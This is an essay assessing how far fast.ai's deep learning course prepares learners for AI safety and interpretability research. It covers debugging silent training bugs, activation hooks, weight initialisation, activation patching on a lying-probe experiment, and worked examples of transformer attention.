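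The paper also changes what the network predicts. By copying its input, the network could predict the noise when a picture is almost all noise, or the clean image when there is hardly any. Karras and colleagues therefore have it predict a mixture, mostly the clean image at high noise levels and mostly the noise at low ones. A learner who reproduces this can check the variance of the inputs and targets at several noise levels before training. Reproducing a safety paper calls for similar early checks, such as confirming that the dataset has the reported number of examples or that the unmodified model gets the reported score.

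### Following Howard's code and writing one's own

In *Lesson 10*, Howard tells learners that by the end they will understand why things work, how to debug problems, and how to implement new papers. The promise of "a deep understanding of diffusion models" in the course summary deserves less weight because, according to a note in *Part 2 overview*, fast.ai had GPT-4 write the summary in Howard's style. Howard also says that people who took earlier versions of part 2 have published papers and joined well-regarded labs, but this evidence may have the same selection problem as the success stories from part 1.

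Learners can rebuild a library without understanding it, because they can type Howard's code line by line, get the right output, and still be unable to write it without him. Kemer says that the notebook on his blog is not his own content and that he has only added notes to help himself understand it. Strick van Linschoten (2022), in *From the foundation up*, went further and repeated lesson 10 with pictures of clothes instead of digits. But that dataset has the same image size and number of categories as the digits, so most of the code needs no change. Bakshi's comparison of ten versions is better evidence of understanding, because he asked how each one scales and found his own answer.

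Howard addresses this problem by telling learners to pause the video and experiment whenever they see unfamiliar code, and by setting homework that goes beyond the lesson. A harder test would be to close the notebook, write a Learner from an empty file, and predict what a change to the loss will do before running it. Someone who can do this has learned much more than someone who has only watched all seventeen lessons.

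Image generation may not be worth this effort for a safety experimenter. In the later lessons, learners implement four *samplers*, methods for getting from noise to a finished picture in fewer steps. Most language models choose one token at a time, so these methods don't apply to them. A few newer language models do use diffusion, but safety researchers seldom study them. Measures of image quality and the design of image-sharpening networks also have little to do with most safety work.

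Howard argues that diffusion is a good project because it combines nearly every important technique in deep learning, including transformers, autoencoders and contrastive learning. This doesn't justify the time spent on samplers, but it is a fair defence of the project as a whole. DiffEdit's comparison of "horse" and "zebra", for instance, resembles a common method in interpretability, where researchers run a language model on two contrasting prompts and subtract one set of activations from the other.

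Image generators can follow a description more closely by amplifying the difference it makes to the predicted noise. The program predicts the noise with the description (t) and without it (u), then computes u + g × (t − u), where g sets the amount of amplification. With u = 0.2, t = 0.3 and g = 7.5, the result is 0.95, far above both predictions. Researchers can steer a language model in a similar way, by adding a multiple of the difference between two sets of activations. In both cases, too large a multiple can ruin the output.

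Autoencoders apply even more directly. In lesson 15, learners train one to compress and reconstruct images. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a language model's activations instead, and a common version penalizes the size of the latents to keep them sparse. A learner who had built miniai could add that penalty in a short `after_loss` callback, once the network made its latents available. She would not need the diffusion samplers, but she would still have to collect the activations and find out whether the latents mean anything.

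## Debugging a network by measuring its activations

Training code can contain a serious mistake and still run to the end without an error message. Training reduces the loss under whatever calculation the program actually performs, so if that calculation keeps any useful pattern in the data, the network learns some of it and works only somewhat worse than it should. In lessons 16 and 17, Howard teaches learners to find some of these mistakes by recording every layer's activations during training. He does this with PyTorch hooks, which interpretability researchers also use to collect data for probes and to replace activations.

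### Mistakes that raise no error

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that neural network training "fails silently". In one of his examples, a programmer flips training photos left to right but forgets to flip the labels. The network can still do well, because it can learn to recognise flipped photos and reverse its answer. In another, a programmer means to cap the gradients but caps the loss, so training ignores the examples with the largest errors. An off-by-one indexing error may also give a language model the token it is supposed to predict, which would make its loss look excellent.

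Matthew Rahtz described a much longer search for a bug in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). He was reproducing a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind in which agents were trained on human feedback instead of an ordinary reward. People compared pairs of short video clips, and a network called the reward predictor learned from their choices how to score behaviour. Rahtz's agents did not learn, and he spent a couple of months looking for the reason. The agent and the reward predictor both received the video frames, but he had forgotten to normalise them for the predictor.

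The predictor's accuracy had looked fine throughout. He found the bug because using the difference between successive frames as input improved training more than seemed reasonable, even in a very simple environment. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the constant background, which made him suspect the scale of the inputs.

Rahtz also found that he had implemented dropout wrongly. The predictor processed the two clips with two copies of the same network, but dropout switched off different activations in each copy. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the predictor's accuracy stayed the same. *cnn debugging*, a set of slides for a lab course at the Czech Technical University, tells students to ask whether one bug could be compensating for another. That may have happened here. Because bugs can compensate for each other, a worse result after a fix does not show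 that the fix was wrong.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a fast program usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they may round numbers differently and so give the same token different probabilities. In its 2025 technical report on MiniMax-M1, the Chinese company MiniMax wrote that this mismatch kept the reward from growing, although smaller models had not shown it. Its engineers compared the two programs layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large activations in the output layer. When they ran that layer with 32-bit numbers, the reward began to rise.

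Small differences matter here because they multiply across tokens. If the training program gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability 0.1% too low, it gives the whole answer only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the right probability. If this error kept a model from learning, an experimenter studying whether the model would learn to cheat on its tests might see a flat reward and wrongly conclude that it would not.

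### Cheap checks before an expensive run

Karpathy recommends several tests that take minutes. The first is to check the starting loss. An untrained classifier with n categories should give each one a probability of about 1/n, so its cross-entropy loss should be about ln n. That is 2.3 for ten categories and 10.8 for a new language model with 50,000 possible tokens. A starting loss of 15 would mean that the model initially gives high probabilities to wrong answers.

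He also trains on as few as two examples until the loss is close to zero. If the network can't memorise two examples, the code has a bug. Then he replaces all the inputs with zeros and trains again. The result should be worse, and if it isn't, the network was not using its inputs.

Another of his checks uses gradients to find which inputs an output depends on. The researcher takes the output for one text in a batch, treats it as the loss, and computes the gradient for every input in the batch. Only that text should have a nonzero gradient. If another text has one too, the code is mixing examples together. In a language model, she can do the same with the output at the fifth token. A nonzero gradient at the sixth token means that the output wrongly depends on a later token.

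Rahtz's runs could take ten hours, and when he tested the first idea that came to mind, as he would with ordinary code, he could lose a week. He learned to think more before each run, spending up to an hour, and sometimes several days, working out which explanations were plausible and what evidence would distinguish them. He kept a log of his current aim, his hypotheses, the question each run was meant to answer, and the results. Before starting a run he asked how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined the failure, fixed its most likely cause, and asked again.

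Rahtz had planned three months for the project but needed eight, along with about $850 of computing. Getting the program to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. Coding assistants now make the first version much quicker to write, but they don't shorten a ten-hour training run. Howard's habit of trying dozens of ideas that each take a minute to test suits the small networks in the course, but Rahtz's approach is better for a fine-tuning job that runs overnight.

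### Recording what each layer does

In lesson 16, Howard deliberately breaks a small convolutional network by training it with a very high learning rate of 0.6. The training data is Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. The loss falls for a while and then training collapses. To find out why, he records the mean and standard deviation of each layer's activations after every batch.

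He first writes a special network that keeps these records itself. Then he gets the same result with hooks, which work on an existing network without any change to its code. A minimal version for one layer looks like this:

```
stats = []

def record(layer, inputs, output):
    stats.append((output.mean().item(), output.std().item()))

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(record)
```

PyTorch now runs `record` every time data passes through the layer. The function receives the layer, its input and its output, as fastai's documentation explains in *Model hooks*. PyTorch also has backward hooks, which run when it computes the gradients. Calling `handle.remove()` detaches a hook. A forgotten hook would keep collecting numbers, so Howard builds a small class that removes all the hooks automatically when training ends.

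In his plots, the activations start close to zero, grow exponentially, crash, and grow again, several times over. After about thirty batches, the standard deviation in the later layers is almost zero. Nearly all the activations within each of these layers are then the same, so the layer passes on hardly any information about the picture.

A layer's mean and standard deviation don't show whether most of its activations are tiny and a few are enormous, so Howard adds a histogram that sorts the activations by absolute size into 50 bins. He draws each batch's histogram as a column of pixels, with brighter colours for fuller bins, and puts the columns side by side. In a healthy layer, the colours fade smoothly from bottom to top and the picture changes little over time. The picture for his broken network has a thick bright band along the bottom, where the near-zero activations are.

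Howard then computes the share of activations in the two smallest bins. For the last layer, the share is close to 100% almost from the beginning. He advises learners who see the rise-and-crash pattern early to stop and restart, because the network will probably never recover.

A healthy layer can have a large share of near-zero activations. After a ReLU, about half may be zero at the start of training. The chart also looks the same whether 90% of a layer's units never respond or every unit responds to a different 10% of the pictures. In the first case the layer is mostly dead, but in the second it could be working well, and a sparse autoencoder is designed to behave that way. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to count how many units stay at zero across a large number of examples.

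Monitoring code can also have silent bugs. In the forum thread *Lesson 10 Discussion & Wiki (2019)*, a learner noticed that the activation plots from the previous edition spiked every 108 batches, although the training data had only 98. The learner worked out that the code was also recording the validation batches, and someone admitted the mistake in a reply. In the current edition, Howard's hook callback for miniai checks that the network is training before it records anything.

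If a researcher accidentally shuffled the labels, a network's activations could look healthy while it learned nothing useful. Howard therefore goes too far when he claims that a network is very probably training properly if its layers keep a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. The plots are good for finding numerical problems, but Karpathy's checks and a look at the data are more likely to catch semantic mistakes such as shuffled labels.

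### Why activations explode or vanish

The exponential growth follows from how a linear layer works. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of n inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the starting weights are random, independent of each other and of the inputs, with a mean of 0 and a variance of v. Each product wᵢxᵢ then has a mean of 0 and a variance of v times the average squared input, written E[x²]. The products are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

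Var(y) = n × v × E[x²]

If the inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, E[x²] is 1. With 512 inputs and weights of variance 1, the output has a variance of 512 and a standard deviation of √512, or about 22.6. Each later layer multiplies the standard deviation by about 22.6 again. After 28 layers it is about 8.5 × 10³⁷, and the largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the 29th layer overflows to infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another then gives NaN ("not a number"). In the 16-bit format float16, which has a limit of 65,504, the fourth layer would already overflow.

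Howard demonstrates this in *Lesson 17* with 100 inputs and fifty layers, leaving out the ReLUs. Each layer multiplies the standard deviation by √100 = 10, and the activations become NaN. When he makes the weights a hundred times smaller, each layer multiplies the standard deviation by 0.1, and after fifty layers the activations round to zero.

To keep the variance at 1, n × v has to equal 1, so the weights need a variance of 1/n. With 512 inputs, that is a standard deviation of about 0.044. This is called Glorot initialisation, after Xavier Glorot.

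Adding a ReLU changes the variance the weights need. If y is spread evenly around 0 with a variance of 1, the ReLU removes half of the total squared value, so the next layer receives inputs with E[x²] = ½. That layer's output variance is n × v × ½, so keeping it at 1 requires a weight variance of 2/n, or a standard deviation of 0.0625 with 512 inputs. This is called Kaiming initialisation, after Kaiming He. Without the extra factor of 2, each layer halves the variance, and after fifty layers the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.00000003.

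### Repairing the network

Howard applies these repairs to the clothes classifier in *Lesson 17*, watching the plots after each change:

| Starting weights | Other changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's default | None | Training collapses |
| Variance of 2/n | None | 70% |
| Variance of 2/n | Inputs rescaled to mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 85% |
| Variance of 2/n, adjusted for the new function | Rescaled inputs; ReLU replaced by a shifted version | 87% |
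| Layer-by-layer scaling (LSUV) | Rescaled inputs; shifted ReLU | 86% |

The 70% result puzzles Howard at first, because the plots still look wrong even though the weights were right. Then he remembers that he never normalised the images. Their pixels have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so E[x²] is 0.28² + 0.35², or about 0.2 instead of 1. The first layer's outputs therefore have less than half the intended standard deviation. Rahtz lost two months to much the same mistake, but Howard finds it in minutes because he is looking at the statistics of each layer.

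The ReLU causes another problem because its outputs are never negative, so they can't average 0 unless they are all 0. Howard invents a replacement that multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of setting them to 0, then subtracts 0.4 from every result. For inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average output is about −0.04, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary ReLU.

This calculation depends on the exact function, and many networks use more complicated ones. *Layer-wise sequential unit variance* (LSUV), which Dmytro Mishkin and Jiri Matas proposed in *All You Need Is a Good Init*, avoids the algebra. The program sends one batch through the network and measures the first layer's output. It then subtracts the mean from the layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to each sum, and divides the weights by the standard deviation. It repeats both steps until the mean is 0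 and the standard deviation is 1. In Howard's network, the first layer starts with a mean of −0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.46. The program then adjusts the later layers in order, because changing one layer alters the inputs of all the layers after it.

After initialisation sets the scale of the activations, *normalisation* layers keep correcting it during training. Layer normalisation, for instance, subtracts the mean of all the activations for one example and divides by their standard deviation, then usually applies a learned scale and shift. Howard's example of a standard deviation uses the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 18, which have a mean of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 6.87. Normalising them gives about −0.76, −0.62, −0.33 and 1.71. He points out that the one large number has an outsized effect on the standard deviation. Dividing by that standard deviation would therefore also squeeze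 the other three numbers closer together.

Howard never tries rescaled inputs with the default weights, so his table can't show how much of the jump to 85% needed both changes. He also shows only one run of each version, which is too few to tell whether a version that scores 87% is better than one that scores 86%. These gaps don't matter for building a good classifier, but they would matter in a paper that claimed to explain why training had failed.

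A learner's post in *Lesson 24 official topic* shows why the distinction matters. The learner used Kaiming initialisation for the U-Net, the network that removes noise in the image generator, and the loss stayed at 1 for a while before it fell. The targets have a variance of 1, so a network that always outputs 0 gets a loss of 1. Plots showed that the loss began to fall when the mean activations settled near 0. The learner concluded that the network had to compensate for extremely large activations before it could learn anything else.

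This explanation is plausible because the U-Net's blocks add their output to their input, so if each block preserves the variance, the sum has twice the variance of the input. Ten such blocks would multiply the variance by 1,024. But the plots only show that two things happened at about the same time. To test the explanation, the learner could shrink each block's starting weights, change nothing else, and see whether the plateau disappears.

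Safety experimenters will use these repairs mainly for layers they add themselves, such as a sparse autoencoder. Running LSUV on a trained language model would rescale its learned weights and could ruin it. A mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 are also not necessarily normal for such a model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a few activations in language models can be 100,000 times as large as the others, and that the models didn't work properly without them. It's safer to compare a suspicious run with a healthy run of the same model than with Howard's plots.

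### A good loss and bad pictures

The instructors also run into silent failures in the diffusion lessons, some of which Howard taught with Jonathan Whitaker and Tanishq Mathew Abraham. In *Lesson 22* they recall that they had meant to scale their first diffusion model's inputs to between −1 and 1, but the code did not do so. When they looked into it, they found that the intended range was a poor choice anyway, and they settled on −0.5 to 0.5. The episode is listed in the chapters of *Lesson 21* as "Fixing (?) UNet feeding".

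In a more instructive case from the same lesson, Howard trained a diffusion model without giving it the noise level of each input picture. Diffusion models normally receive this as a number, but he suspected that it could be inferred from the picture. The model's loss was 0.034, against 0.033 for the normal model, but many of the pictures it generated were still full of noise. Their FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 22, compared with about 3 for normal models.

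The generating program assumed that each step removed exactly the planned amount of noise. Without the number, the model sometimes removed a little more or less, and these errors spoiled the result. Howard had already trained a second network to estimate how noisy a picture is, so he used its estimates to correct each step. At first this also failed. The instructors printed the smallest and largest values and found that the average was about right, but one or two numbers climbed to 150, then 212 million, then infinity. Howard limited each estimate to a range around the median of its batch, and the FID improved to 3.88, compared with 3.2 for the normal model. He said he would have to repeat the runs to know whether the remaining difference was real.

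The noise estimator predicts a proportion between 0 and 1, and it worked badly until he converted the proportion p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out the values near the ends, so that 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. Without the conversion, he says, he would have concluded that a network can't estimate how noisy a picture is. Someone who trains a probe and finds nothing could make the same mistake. Before she reports that a model's activations contain no information about lying, she should check that her probe can find something certainly there, such as the language of the text.

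### From recording to patching

A hook that records statistics needs only a small change to save activations for a probe. In most language models, a layer's output has three dimensions: the text, the token and the activation. This version keeps the activations at the last token of each text:

```
saved = []

def save(layer, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output[:, -1].detach().clone())
```

Without `detach`, PyTorch would also keep the information it needs to compute gradients, which would soon fill the memory. Saving 4,096 activations for one token from each of 1,000 texts takes about 16 megabytes. Saving them for all 200 tokens of each text would take more than 3 gigabytes.

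Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the program pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. If it adds them on the right, `-1` selects padding for every text except the longest. The probe will still train without an error, and it may even score above chance if the lying answers tend to be shorter. Some layers also return several values, so a hook on one of them has to select the activations first.

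Howard tells learners in lesson 16 that hooks, unlike callbacks, can't change things. That is not quite right. If a forward hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it in place of the layer's real output, and this makes *activation patching* possible. Suppose a researcher takes one question from the honest-or-lying probe experiment and runs it under both instructions. She saves one layer's activations from the honest run as `honest`, and attaches this hook before repeating the lying run:

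```
def patch(layer, inputs, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, -1] = honest
    return output
```

The later layers now receive the honest activations at the last token, while everything else comes from the lying run. To measure the effect, she can use the difference between the model's score for the true answer and its score for the false one:

effect = (patched − lying) / (honest − lying)

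If the difference is 4 in the honest run, −3 in the lying run and 1.2 with the patch, the effect is (1.2 + 3) / (4 + 3), or 60%. A probe can show that a layer's activations contain information about lying, but the model may never use that information. Patching changes the activations and measures what happens to the answer, so it's much better evidence that the activations affect the answer.

### Choosing the comparison

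*Part 2 overview* lists hooks, activation statistics and LSUV among the topics, but neither probes nor activation patching. Learners could write the code above after lesson 16, but they haven't practised deciding which two runs to compare or what the result means. Rahtz noticed a similar gap after his eight months of debugging. He felt that his engineering had improved a lot, but that the research ability he had wanted to improve had hardly changed.

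The 60% effect has at least two explanations. The honest activations may carry something like a decision to tell the truth. Or the model may already have worked out the true answer by that layer, and the patch simply copied the answer across. Inserting other activations into the lying run helps to separate them:

| Activations inserted | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The lying run's own | Any change in the answer means that the code has a bug |
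| From an honest answer to a different question | If the true answer still gains, the patch carries more than one particular answer |
| From the same question with an unrelated instruction, such as "answer briefly" | If the effect is just as large, removing the instruction to lie may be enough |
| From another lying run with different wording | A large effect would mean that the measure responds to wording |

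The choice of layer also matters. The model computes its next token from the last layer's activations at the last token, so patching there transfers the whole prediction and always gives an effect of 100%. A researcher who tried every layer and reported the largest effect would pick the last layer and learn nothing about lying.

She should also patch in the other direction, inserting the lying activations into the honest run. If honest activations make the lying run truthful but lying activations leave the honest run unchanged, the layer can influence the answer, but the model probably has other ways to produce the true answer. A small effect in one layer is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may have compensated for the change. She needs to repeat the comparison on many questions that she did not use to choose the layer, and report the spread of the effects along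 with their average.

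## How far the course prepares learners for transformer research

Hooks work the same way on an image network and a language model, but a researcher has to know how a transformer moves information to decide where to attach a hook and which token to read. Parts 1 and 2 together last almost 44 hours, according to a count in the forum thread *Lesson 25 official topic*, and only two lessons focus on transformers. Learners fine-tune a transformer in lesson 4 without looking inside it, and in lesson 24 they build most of one to generate images of clothes rather than text.

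### Scoring patent phrases in lesson 4

In lesson 4, Howard replaces fastai with Hugging Face's Transformers, partly to show learners the same ideas in a second library. According to the transcript *Lesson 4*, learners use it to fine-tune DeBERTa v3, a pretrained model from Microsoft. The data come from a Kaggle competition and contain 36,473 pairs of phrases from patents, each with a similarity score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. "Abatement" and "forest region", for example, score 0. Learners join the two phrases and the patent's category into one string, with a label before each piece so that the model can tell them apart, and train the model to output the score.

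Learners first have to turn the text into numbers. A *tokeniser* splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its position in the model's vocabulary. The word "of" becomes 265, "platypus" is a single token, and "g'day" takes three. Howard warns learners to use the tokeniser that came with the pretrained model, because a different one would assign different numbers. The warning also applies to chat models, which are trained with particular markers around each speaker's turn. If an experimenter leaves the markers out, the model still produces answers, but she may be measuring the effect of an unfamiliar format.

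Howard also explains the origins of language model fine-tuning. For ULMFiT, a method he developed with Sebastian Ruder, he trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles, which it eventually did correctly more than 30% of the time. He then trained it further on film reviews, and finally fine-tuned it to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The first two stages needed no labels, because the next word is already in the text. AI companies still start by training models to predict the next token in a huge amount of text.

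Howard's account of transformers is misleading. He says they "didn't really allow you to predict the next word", so researchers deleted random words and had the model fill the gaps. That describes BERT and similar models, which can use the words both before and after each token. DeBERTa v3 is trained on a variant of this task, detecting words that another network has replaced. But in 2018 OpenAI had already trained its first GPT model, also a transformer, to predict the next token. Howard says he will probably explain the obstacle in part 2, but lesson 24 does not return to it.

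His advice on long documents is also out of date. He suggests trying ULMFiT for anything over about 2,000 words, because a transformer has to process the whole text at once and needs a lot of memory. Many current language models accept texts a hundred times as long.

The lesson's notebook, *Getting started with Kaggle, NLP and HuggingFace for absolute beginners*, presents classification as perhaps the most useful application of language processing. A safety researcher who wants to count the refusals among 50,000 answers from a chat model could label 1,000 of them by hand and fine-tune a small classifier on those, as learners do with the patents.

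Classification does not require much knowledge of the network. In *Lesson 4 official topic*, a forum member writes that people can use transformers effectively while treating them as a black box. That is fair for the patent competition, but interpretability researchers need to understand how transformers work internally. Nanda and Smith write in *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* that the need to understand every moving part of the architecture is probably the biggest difference between mechanistic interpretability and ordinary machine learning.

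Learners who also read the course book get somewhat closer to a GPT-type model. On its page for lesson 4, fast.ai says the lesson draws partly on chapter 10. In that chapter, readers practise predicting and sampling tokens by training a language model on film reviews and using it to write new ones, though the model is a recurrent network rather than a transformer.

### Attention between pixels in lesson 24

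Howard introduces attention with a picture of a rabbit. To draw one ear properly, the network may need information from the other ear, but a convolution mostly uses nearby pixels. *Attention* lets each position take a weighted average of information from all other positions.

In Lesson 24, Howard builds self-attention for a 16 by 16 grid with 32 activations at each position. He flattens the grid into a sequence of 256 positions because the method was designed for text. Three linear layers turn each position's activations into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The network compares queries with keys to calculate the weights for averaging the values. Howard says he doesn't find the three names helpful, and he introduces the calculation without them.

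One set of attention weights tends to concentrate on a single position, because softmax exaggerates the highest score. Howard addresses this by splitting the 32 activations into four groups of eight, called *heads*, and running attention separately on each. He implements this by treating each group as a separate image in the batch, which takes two new lines of code.

Before he introduces attention heads, Howard copies the weights of his single-head version into the attention block from Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, and confirms that both blocks give the same output. Someone who has written her own GPT-2 can likewise load the published weights and compare the results layer by layer. This can also catch mistakes that raise no error, like the unintended activation function Howard notices in one of his own small networks during the lesson.

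By the end, learners have a complete transformer block. It normalises the activations, applies attention and adds the result to its input. It then normalises again, applies a small two-layer network (an MLP) to each position separately, and adds that result too. GPT-2's blocks follow the same sequence of steps. In lesson 25, learners run a generator that has a stack of transformer blocks in the middle, using spectrograms (images of sound) of birdsong.

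Attention did not clearly improve Howard's generated images. He suspects it may help only with larger pictures. This is hard to test because the attention weights take up memory, and their number grows with the square of the number of positions. The 16 by 16 grid needs 65,536 weights per head, while a 256 by 256 picture would need about 4.3 billion. Modern software for language models saves memory by never storing the full table of weights, so a researcher who wants to inspect them may have to switch to a slower version of attention.

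### The language lessons that did not appear

Howard put off *cross-attention*, in which the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another, until language processing. In *Lesson 25* he postponed language processing to the next part, because so much had happened since the course began, including GPT-4, that he wanted to cover it in depth.

When learners asked when that would be, a reply in *Lesson 25 official topic* told them to have no expectations about its date or contents, because it "could be weeks, months, or years!" More than three years later, it still does not seem to exist. For the newer How To Solve It With Code, *Course Details* lists topics such as coding puzzles, faster array calculations and web programming.

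In 2024, Howard explained this change of direction by comparing language models to the iPhone, which let people use the internet without understanding its protocols. Most users of AI probably don't need to know how a model is trained, but someone running safety experiments does, just as a network engineer needs to understand the protocols.

fast.ai does have an older language course, from 2019. AIhub's *fast ai release new courses and more* (2020) lists attention and the transformer among its topics, after recurrent networks and older methods. Forum members recommended it to people waiting for the new part, along with Andrej Karpathy's videos, which build language models step by step up to a small GPT. Karpathy's series is the better choice for someone who has finished part 2, because it deals directly with what lesson 24 leaves out.

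### One attention head on three tokens

A GPT-type model is a *decoder-only transformer*, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. Suppose its input is "the cat sat" and it represents each token with two numbers (the smallest GPT-2 uses 768). For a token with the vector (a, b), let the query be (b, a), the key (a, b) and the value (2a, b). In a real model, training determines these rules.

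| Token | Vector | Query | Key | Value | Weights on "the", "cat", "sat" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| cat | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.804, 0.196, 0 | (1.61, 0.39) |
| sat | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.198, 0.401, 0.401 | (1.20, 1.20) |

The head multiplies the query for "cat" by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. The score for "the" is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, and the scores for "cat" and "sat" are 0 and 2. The head then divides each score by √2 because each query has two numbers. Without this step, longer queries would produce larger scores, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token.

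The head then applies the *causal mask*, replacing the score for "sat" with minus infinity because that token comes after "cat". Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by the total. Since e^1.41 is about 4.11, e^0 is 1 and e^−∞ is 0, the weights are 4.11/5.11, 1/5.11 and 0. The output is 0.804 × (2, 0) + 0.196 × (0, 2), or about (1.61, 0.39).

One more linear layer, the output projection, adjusts this result. If it simply halves both numbers, the head adds (0.80, 0.20) to the original vector for "cat", which becomes (0.80, 2.20). The whole calculation for "cat" overlaps with lesson 24 as follows:

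| Step | Result for "cat" | Lesson 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the token into a vector | (0, 2) | Missing; lesson 4 covers tokens, lesson 8 embeddings |
| Add information about position | Left out here | Mentioned briefly, for image transformers |
| Compute query, key and value | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 2) | Taught |
| Multiply the query by every key | 2, 0, 2 | Taught |
| Divide by the square root of the query's length | 1.41, 0, 1.41 | Taught |
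| Mask later tokens | 1.41, 0, −∞ | Missing |
| Apply softmax | 0.804, 0.196, 0 | Taught |
| Average the values | (1.61, 0.39) | Taught |
| Project the result and add it to the vector | (0.80, 2.20) | Taught |

The omitted mask takes little code, but next-word prediction depends on it. Without it, the weights for "cat" would be about 0.45, 0.11 and 0.45, so almost half of what the head collects at this position would come from "sat", the word the model is supposed to predict. The training loss would be very low, but the model would fail when generating text, because the next token doesn't exist yet. Howard's image network predicts noise, so it can safely attend to every position.

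Adding a mask to the single-head version of Howard's attention takes two lines, the second and third below. Here `n` is the number of tokens and `d` the length of a query:

```
scores = q @ k.transpose(1, 2) / math.sqrt(d)
future = torch.ones(n, n).triu(1).bool()
scores = scores.masked_fill(future, float('-inf'))
out = scores.softmax(dim=-1) @ v
```

The mask has to be applied before softmax. If a learner applied softmax first and then set the weights on later tokens to zero, "cat" would keep weights of 0.45 and 0.11, which add up to about 0.55 instead of 1. Both weights would also depend on the score for "sat", because softmax included it in the total it divided by, so some information about the next token would still leak through. Karpathy's gradient test for later tokens would catch this mistake.

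### From one head to a GPT

The vectors for the three tokens are now (2, 0), (0.80, 2.20) and (1.60, 1.60). Interpretability researchers call these vectors the *residual stream*. Each attention layer and each MLP reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. Howard teaches this addition with ResNets in lesson 18 and again in lesson 24. He doesn't treat the stream as something to study, though most interpretability methods do.

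To predict a token, the model uses an *unembedding*, a table of weights that turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "down", with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the model had no further layers, the final vector for "sat" would give scores of 1.6, 1.6, 0 and 3.2. Softmax would then give "down" a probability of 69%.

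Because each layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can split that score of 3.2 by source. The original vector for "sat" contributes 1 + 1 = 2, and the attention head contributes 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. This method is called *direct logit attribution*. In a real model, a final normalisation step complicates it slightly.

If "down" is the correct next word, the loss at this position is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. At the other two positions, the model gives "cat" a 6% chance after "the" and "sat" a 3% chance after "the cat", for losses of 2.82 and 3.48. The average loss is 2.22, worse than the 1.39 the model would get by treating all four words as equally likely, so it needs training. Learners know cross-entropy from image classification, but they still have to learn to match each prediction with the token that follows it.

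*Sampling* turns the probabilities into text. The program can either pick the most likely token every time or draw one at random. It often divides the scores by a *temperature* first. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "down" rises from 69% to 92%. Two models with identical weights may therefore break a rule at different rates if they are tested at different temperatures.

The mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the keys and values for "the cat sat" do not change when "down" is added. The program can store them in a *cache* and process only the new token, instead of running all the text through the model again. To write 1,000 tokens from a one-token prompt, the model then processes about 1,000 positions instead of 500,000. However, the cache uses memory. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, stores 8 key heads and 8 value heads of 128 numbers each in every one of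 its 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes per token in 16-bit numbers.

Caching can change the result of an experiment, though a researcher may think it affects only speed. Suppose a hook edits a layer's output at the last token while the model generates an answer. With a cache, each new token passes through the hook once, and the effects of earlier edits remain in the stored keys and values of later layers. Without a cache, the program reruns the whole text for every new token and edits only the last position, so the earlier edits are lost.

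Transformers also need information about word order. Lesson 24 covers sine and cosine embeddings in detail, but uses them to give the image generator the noise level of a picture. Howard mentions near the end that transformers use similar embeddings for position. GPT-2 learns its position vectors instead, and many newer models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Part 2 graduates will find the idea familiar, but they will have to learn the method their model uses.

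### What graduates can already do

Someone new to mechanistic interpretability should be able to write a small GPT-2 and apply a few core techniques to it: activation patching, linear probes, sparse autoencoders, and searching a dataset for the texts that activate a unit most strongly. Steering vectors are a useful addition. The table also covers four other tasks that safety experimenters often face. A score of 0 means the course teaches almost nothing specific to the task, 1 means it teaches some of the task, 2 most of it, and 3 means learners do the whole task during the course. The scores are judgements based on the lessons, since nobody seems to have tested graduates on these tasks.

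| Task | Part 1 graduate | Part 2 graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a text classifier | 3: does this with the patents | 3: same |
| Write GPT-2 from scratch | 1: knows tokens, embeddings and training loops, but not attention | 2: has built the blocks; lacks the mask, unembedding, sampling and cache |
| Train a linear probe | 1: can fit and validate a classifier, but has not collected activations | 2: can collect them with hooks; has not chosen tokens or layers in a language model |
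| Patch activations | 0: has not used hooks | 1: can write the hook, but has not designed the comparison |
| Use a sparse autoencoder | 0: has not built an autoencoder | 1: has built ordinary ones, on images |
| Find the most activating texts | 1: has sorted photos by loss | 2: can record activations and sort by them |
| Steer a model | 0: has not changed activations | 1: has amplified a text description's effect in an image generator |
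| Train with reinforcement learning | 0: no practice with rewards | 0: can write a new loss, but has no practice with rewards |
| Train on several GPUs | 0: uses one | 1: has used a suitable library, but for faster training |
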